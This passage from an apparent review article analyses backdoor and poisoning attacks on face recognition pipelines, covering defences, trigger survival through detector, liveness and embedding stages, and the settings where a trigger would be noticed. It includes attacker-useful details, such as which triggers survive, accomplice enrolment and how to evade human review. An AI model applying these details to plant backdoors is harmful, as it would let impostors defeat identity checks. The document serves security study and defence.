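*From Detection to Correction* uses vision-language models to search the images directly, so its detection step does not depend on the face recognition model's activations. The majority vote of five models described earlier caught all 27 poisoned faces in two test sets and wrongly flagged six of 173 clean ones. With only 27 poisoned faces, the true detection rate could be as low as 87%. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, the vote caught all ten poisoned images and wrongly flagged two of 90 clean ones.

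However, the prompt specified what the models should search for. The makeup trigger was also a preset pattern blended onto parts of the face, which is simpler than the makeup that Sun and colleagues' generator fits to each person. The test therefore doesn't show whether the vote would detect their more natural version.

The second stage tries to repair each flagged image x by changing it in small steps:

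$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left[x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\right]$$

Each of the 200 steps shifts the pixels by α in the direction that makes a classifier more confident in the person's true name y. The operation Π_ε keeps every pixel within ε of its value in the flagged image. The researchers report that the classifier gave the correct name for every repaired image.

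This evidence is much weaker than it sounds. The procedure makes an adversarial example in the standard way, except that it pushes the image towards the right name instead of a wrong one, so it can succeed without removing the trigger. The largest change to any pixel averaged 57 of 255 brightness steps in one set of faces and 85 in the other, although *From Detection to Correction* describes the changes as imperceptible.

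The repair also requires a classifier trained only on clean images, which a developer with poisoned data doesn't have, and the true name of the person in the image. In a false-label attack, the training label is the target's name, so the repair would push the image towards the target. At a camera, the system is supposed to find out the true name. If the operator used the name the attacker claims, the repair would help the attacker.

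### Comparing two models

Another defence compares the answers of two models and needs no assumptions about what the trigger looks like. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, developed it for open-set systems. Two models give the same face different embeddings, so the researchers trained a linear translation from one to the other on a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces:

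$$s = \cos\big(W e_1 + c,\; e_2\big)$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two embeddings of the same image, and W and c define the translation. On an ordinary image the models should agree, so the similarity s is high. If one model has a backdoor and the trigger is present, its embedding moves towards the target while the other model's stays near the real person. This lowers s, which raises an alarm.

They tested two digital triggers, a large checkerboard and a small square, each of which made one specific person pass as another specific person. The table shows the results for a backdoored model (FaceNet) paired with a clean model of another type (InsightFace). The ranges cover both directions of translation.

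| Clean images rejected | Checkerboard images missed | Small-square images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76–91% | 77–80% |
| 1% | 37–49% | 32–33% |
| 5% | 2–13% | 5–7% |

At the last setting, the defence catches most attacks, but false alarms would force an airport with 1,000 travellers a day to check 50 of them by hand. Two models of the same type agreed more closely on clean images. When one of them had a backdoor, the defence missed under 2% of checkerboard images and 11–13% of small-square images at a false alarm rate of 1%.

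Unnervik and colleagues expect more effective backdoors to be easier to detect, because a strong backdoor moves the embedding closer to the target and therefore further from the other model's answer. An attacker could avoid this only by planting the same backdoor in both models. They consider that difficult, but it would be easier if both developers trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

They did not test natural triggers. The method should work on them in principle, though worn objects might cause more false alarms. Even when neither model had a backdoor, the checkerboard and the square raised the share of rejected images from 5% to between 13% and 31%. Sunglasses might make two clean models disagree in the same way.

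### Can an ordinary look help the defender?

An attacker who can edit image files has an almost unlimited choice of triggers. Even an 8 by 8 square of black or white pixels allows 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. But a trigger that has to get past a guard must be something people wear, and Raj and colleagues argue that few objects are plausible in any one setting. A defender can therefore search for the trigger among those objects.

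The list doesn't have to contain the exact trigger if the backdoor also responds to similar objects. Wenger and colleagues planted a bandana backdoor that many other accessories also set off, so a developer could discover it by photographing a few volunteers in hats and headbands. Their sunglasses backdoor could be much more selective, and a developer might need an almost identical pair to find it.

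Attackers thus have to choose between a trigger that responds to many similar objects, which is easy to find and often misfires, and one that is harder to find but works only with the right object. They can also require two objects at once. Fifty accessories form 1,225 possible pairs. In ten networks with two-object triggers, brute-force search never placed the right pair among its top five. Raj and colleagues did so in two of the ten, though the pairs they found still set off the backdoor on 89% of images on average.

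Raj and colleagues pasted accessories digitally both to plant the backdoors and to search for them. It is unknown how well the search works on a model trained with photographs of real objects. A developer could extend the list to facial features by testing whether the model keeps giving the same name to smiling people, or to people with edited hair colours and makeup. That would probably expose a backdoor that responds to any smile. It could still miss the makeup attack if the model has learned slight traces left by the attacker's generator, because the developer's editing software would not reproduce them.

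## Do the results hold in complete face recognition systems?

Most of the experiments described so far test a single model on pre-cropped faces. At a bank or an airport, several programs process the image before the system gives an answer, and the trigger has to survive all of them. Such systems are also often open-set, meaning they have to handle faces of people who aren't enrolled.

### From the camera to the match

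Le Roux and colleagues built complete systems from five stages. A detector finds the face and marks five points on it, including the eyes. An alignment program uses these points to rotate, scale and crop the picture. A liveness check then judges whether the picture shows a real person or a printed photograph or screen. If the face passes, another program computes its embedding, and a matcher compares it with the stored embeddings.

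Face detectors rarely miss faces that carry a trigger. The smaller of the two detectors found 99% of faces with a small patch, 97% of those with glasses and 94% of those covered in stripes.

Alignment can crop a trigger out of the picture. These systems always place the eyes at 30% and 70% of the picture's width, a third of the way down. An adult's eyes are about 63 mm apart, so the crop is roughly 16 cm wide and high, reaching from about 5 cm above the eyes to 10–11 cm below them. It excludes a bandana around the neck and most of a hat. Earrings are at its edge, and glasses, beards and makeup are inside it. The crop therefore keeps the same central positions that Wenger and colleagues found most effective, although other systems leave a wider margin.

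The liveness check does most of the filtering. It looks for traces of paper or screens and has nothing to do with backdoors, but an odd mark on a face can also make it reject a real person. One liveness model passed 96% of ordinary live faces and only about 20% of live faces with a small patch. (The paper labels the 96% as a false rejection rate, but a system that turned away nearly all its users would be useless, so the figure must be the share that passes.)

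Some systems also check picture quality. In a test by Le Roux and colleagues, a quality model accepted 90% of faces with the patch (a coloured square on the cheek), 79% of those with a patterned mask and 70% of those with stripes. The overall results of this test are hard to use, because more patched faces reached the embedding stage with the quality check than without it. A filter can only remove images, so other settings must have changed.

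### Closed-set backdoors in open-set systems

Voth and colleagues tested how a backdoor planted in a closed-set classifier behaves when the network is later used to compare people who were not in its training data. They trained four kinds of network on faces of 5 to 100 people, using digitally added sunglasses, physical sunglasses, a hat or a red square as the trigger.

The table shows three of the networks after training on 100 people, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The main figure is the share of ordinary same-person pairs that the system wrongly rejects. The figure in brackets is the share of images with the trigger that the system fails to match to the target. An attacker wants both to be low.

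| Trigger | ArcFace | FaceNet | MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sunglasses | 57.2% (22.6%) | 76.8% (90.0%) | 83.4% (94.6%) |
| Physical sunglasses | 51.2% (53.5%) | 70.4% (–) | 53.3% (81.5%) |
| Hat | 52.3% (27.0%) | 68.2% (80.3%) | 56.4% (75.5%) |
| Red square | 65.6% (34.8%) | 82.9% (96.9%) | 87.6% (99.1%) |

One cell is empty because the published FaceNet figures for physical sunglasses repeat some of ArcFace's, apparently by mistake.

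The attacker's best result is with digital sunglasses on ArcFace, where 77% of images with the trigger match the target. But that network also rejects 57% of honest users, so nobody would deploy it. The clean models that Le Roux and colleagues trained rejected between 5% and 17% of honest users at the same false match rate, though on a different test set.

A stricter threshold weakens the backdoor further. With the hat as the trigger on ArcFace, the success rate falls from 94% at a false match rate of 1% to 73% at 0.1% and 42% at 0.01%.

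In the table, the natural triggers mostly did better than the artificial one, a red square. The hat and the digital sunglasses beat the square on all three networks, and the physical sunglasses lost to it only on ArcFace. On MagFace, the square was barely better than chance at any threshold. On a second set of photographs, however, the square narrowly beat both the hat and the digital sunglasses with ArcFace. The worn objects probably cover more of the face than the square does, so size may explain their advantage.

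Voth and colleagues propose a new loss, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, to make backdoors work in open-set systems. The idea first appeared in Dane's 2023 thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, which describes the loss as a combination of two others. One keeps recognition normal when the trigger is absent, and the other produces the false identity when it is present. Dane reports that the attack is highly effective. *Backdoor Learning on Siamese Networks Using Physical Triggers* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach with FaceNet, treating ordinary recognition and the trigger as separate training tasks. However, attackers can change the loss only if they control the training.

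### Can poisoned data alone be enough?

Le Roux and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need a special loss function. They poisoned 5% of a large dataset, labelled all the poisoned images with the target's name, and trained five kinds of embedding model on it. The attack succeeded on all or nearly all pairs of people who both carried the trigger. With few exceptions, the backdoored models recognised ordinary faces about as well as clean models did.

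This seems to contradict Voth and colleagues, but the two groups poisoned different kinds of training. Le Roux and colleagues started from working models and continued training them on thousands of people, while Voth and colleagues trained on far fewer. Training a network only to tell 100 people apart does little to teach it features that separate strangers, with or without a backdoor. The error rates fit this explanation. With the hat as the trigger, ArcFace rejected 96.5% of ordinary same-person pairs after training on five people and 52.3% after training on 100. Voth and colleagues compare these rates with those of the original recognition systems, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of training on so few people.

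The two groups also measure success differently. Voth and colleagues test how well the network links the trigger to the target identity. This is probably a harder test than the one Le Roux and colleagues use, in which both faces carry the trigger.

The results suggest that a backdoor from a small classifier transfers badly, but that the same kind of poisoning works when it is done in the large-scale training of an open-set model. Even there, the attack is weaker when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, and the small patch then succeeded on at most 14% of pairs in any validation set.

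### Twenty systems with one backdoor each

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models into 20 systems. They then ran 15 attack scenarios, nearly all with a backdoor in only one component.

A backdoored detector can report a face where there is only a trigger (a face generation attack), or mark the points on a real face as if the face were rotated by 30 degrees (a landmark shift attack), so that the alignment program tilts it. A backdoored liveness check accepts a printed or displayed face if the picture carries the trigger. When detectors and liveness checks were attacked on their own, success rates reached 99.6% for detectors and were at least 99.9% for liveness checks.

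To measure how often a trigger gets through the whole system, the researchers multiply three shares:

$$\text{survival rate} = P(\text{detected}) \times P(\text{passes liveness check}) \times P(\text{match})$$

For a patch backdoor in the embedding model, this gives 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The next table covers a system with the smaller detector and the MobileFaceNet embedding model. The last column shows the survival rate with the other liveness model.

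| Backdoored component | Trigger | Passes liveness check | Match | Survival rate | With other liveness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (landmark shift) | Stripes | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector (face generation) | Stripes | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector (face generation) | Half-transparent patch | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% | 27.6% |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
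| Liveness check | Glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Liveness check | Computed pattern (TrojanNN) | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Embedding model | Stripes | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Embedding model | Patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Embedding model | Patterned mask | 20.4% | 97.9% | 19.7% | 23.5% |

The researchers conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a system. The table supports this for some combinations, but the outcome depends heavily on the other components. The highest survival rate, 93.4%, falls to 0.9% when the operator uses a different clean liveness model. TrojanNN, a small pattern computed to activate one neuron strongly, fooled every liveness check in isolation but almost none in a complete system. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that alignment damages the pattern.

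The survival rate also includes the detector and the liveness check only once, although in this scenario both the accomplice, who enrols with the trigger, and the attacker, who uses it later, have to pass them. If their chances of passing are independent, the rate drops from 19.8% to about 4% for the patch in the embedding model, and from 71.3% to about 53% for the stripes. The published rates are closer to the attacker's chances after the accomplice has enrolled, perhaps on a later attempt.

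### Why glasses outlast a patch

Glasses are the only everyday object among the triggers in the table. When the backdoor is in the liveness check, they survive in about half of all cases, while the patch survives in about one in a hundred. This is mainly because the glasses replace part of each face with something identical, rather than because they look natural. A small patch leaves the faces distinguishable. The embedding model has no backdoor in these tests, yet it matches 62.5% of pairs of different people who appear in the same glasses.

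A large trigger can therefore fool components that the attacker did not tamper with. Its success depends on the embedding model. In the ten systems with the smaller detector, the survival rate of the glasses ranged from 15% to 67%, and was lowest with the embedding model that made the fewest false matches on ordinary faces.

In these tests, MobileFaceNet seems to have matched 3–4% of ordinary pairs of different people, over 30 times the rate of one in 1,000 that an operator might choose. A stricter threshold would probably stop many of the matches between people in glasses.

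The stripes survived better than the glasses in most systems, but in the dog study described earlier, people recognised almost every striped picture as poisoned. The liveness check passed most striped faces and rejected most patched ones, so its results don't show what a person would find odd. The stripes are also the hardest trigger to produce in front of a camera because they have to cover the face evenly. The researchers tested them only in edited images.

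Their camera tests used triggers on paper. When the accomplice and the attacker both held the same printed pattern and the detector had a face generation backdoor, the survival rate was above 95%, although the researchers do not say how many attempts this covers. The printed trigger for shifting landmarks worked only intermittently. The beige sticky note worked far less often on a different day. When they looked for the causes, they found that it stopped working if a hand covered two of its sides, someone drew on it, or squeezing it made the light fall unevenly. The model apparently needed clean edges and a large plain area, so an attacker would have to display the note clearly, which would not look casual.

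An attacker may not need a backdoored model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes FIBA, an attack in which one person enrols while wearing a specially computed pattern. Anyone who wears the pattern can then pass as that person. The attack poisons the database of stored faces rather than the training data. The paper's experiments covered five commercial services and three connected devices. In the system from the table, FIBA had a survival rate of 23.6%, slightly above the 19.8% of a patch backdoor in the embedding model, but Le Roux and colleagues note that FIBA's pattern is larger and more conspicuous.

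### Countermeasures

Le Roux and colleagues advise developers to limit the number of photographs per person, train embedding models on many people, and apply the known defences for classifiers to liveness checks. They expect that comparing two models, as described in the last section, will work against these attacks too, provided one model is known to be clean.

They also propose a defence, early identity pruning. When they trained models from scratch, the models learned the poisoned identity faster than any real person, because a fixed trigger is easier to recognise than a face. The defence therefore removes the best-recognised identity from the training data every 500 batches until it has removed ten. With all five kinds of embedding model, the attack success rate fell to zero within 3,000 batches, and the finished models performed about as well as normally trained ones. However, the defence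 also discards the photographs of nine people whose data was not poisoned.

A natural trigger that varies from picture to picture might escape this defence, though the published test does not settle this. Zhu and colleagues found such triggers harder to learn than fixed ones, so an identity tied to real smiles or to glasses of many shapes might not be among the ten the model learns fastest.

### Poisoned images that look like ordinary faces

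Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, attack the liveness check with training images that look almost unchanged. The trigger is a particular picture of a face on a screen. A neural network hides features of this picture in photographs of live people, and the photographs keep their correct label, "live". After training on these photographs, the liveness check should accept the face on the screen as a real person.

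In the best case, the liveness check accepted the trigger every time, and its average error on other images fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%. A different liveness model also accepted the trigger every time, but its error rose from 12.7% to 19.1%, which a developer might notice. On another dataset, the attack succeeded only 43% of the time. These results required injection rates of 50% to 80%, so the attacker would have to supply a very large part of the training data.

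The researchers compared images from their new method with images from two older methods, which left visible stripes. Attacks that changed the pictures more, as measured by the image metric LPIPS, tended to succeed more often, but in some tests the new method had a high success rate with small changes. The researchers report small differences around the eyes and mouth. They did not ask other people to judge the pictures.

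The attack looks natural only in the training data. At the camera, the attacker has to hold up a screen showing a face, which any guard would recognise as a trick. Passing the liveness check is also not enough to produce a match, because the face on the screen has to belong to someone who is enrolled. Iwamatsu and colleagues did not test the matching step.

### Who would see the trigger?

*Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024) lists phones, laptops and automated border gates among the common uses of face recognition. An attacker has different observers in each setting.

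An officer at a staffed border sees the traveller up close and can have hats and glasses removed. This rules out the worn objects with the best camera results and leaves beards, makeup, expressions and the attacker's own face. The evidence for makeup and expressions comes from edited pictures and existing celebrity photographs, so it is weakest for the setting where triggers most need to look natural. If the attack needs an accomplice who enrols with the trigger, the trigger must also appear in the passport photograph and comply with the photo rules. Makeup might comply, but a broad smile or a sticky note would not.

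Nobody watches an attacker who tries to unlock a stolen phone, so the attacker can use a conspicuous trigger, such as a printed square held beside the face or an absurd mask, which only the software could reject. But the phone's owner enrolled without the trigger, so a backdoor that matches two wearers of the same trigger is useless. The trigger would have to make the attacker match an ordinary stored face, as in the master face attacks by Le Roux and colleagues, which mostly failed.

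Their main attack suits a shared system better, such as an unstaffed office door or a banking app in which customers enrol at home. An accomplice can enrol with the trigger, and no bystander sees the accomplice or the attacker use it. A member of staff may still see the stored enrolment picture months later, and glasses would pass that inspection more easily than a coloured square.

A reviewer looking through thousands of named training photographs would not notice one person in sunglasses, but would notice the same sunglasses on many different faces under one name. Counting the photographs under each name would also expose most of the false-label attacks, whatever the trigger looked like. Attackers who expect a careful reviewer need correct labels and nearly invisible changes, like those used by Dao and colleagues and by Iwamatsu and colleagues.

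Many organisations never carry out such a review because they buy a finished model. The attacker can then use crude poisoned images and false labels, and the trigger only has to look ordinary to people who may see it at enrolment or at the camera.
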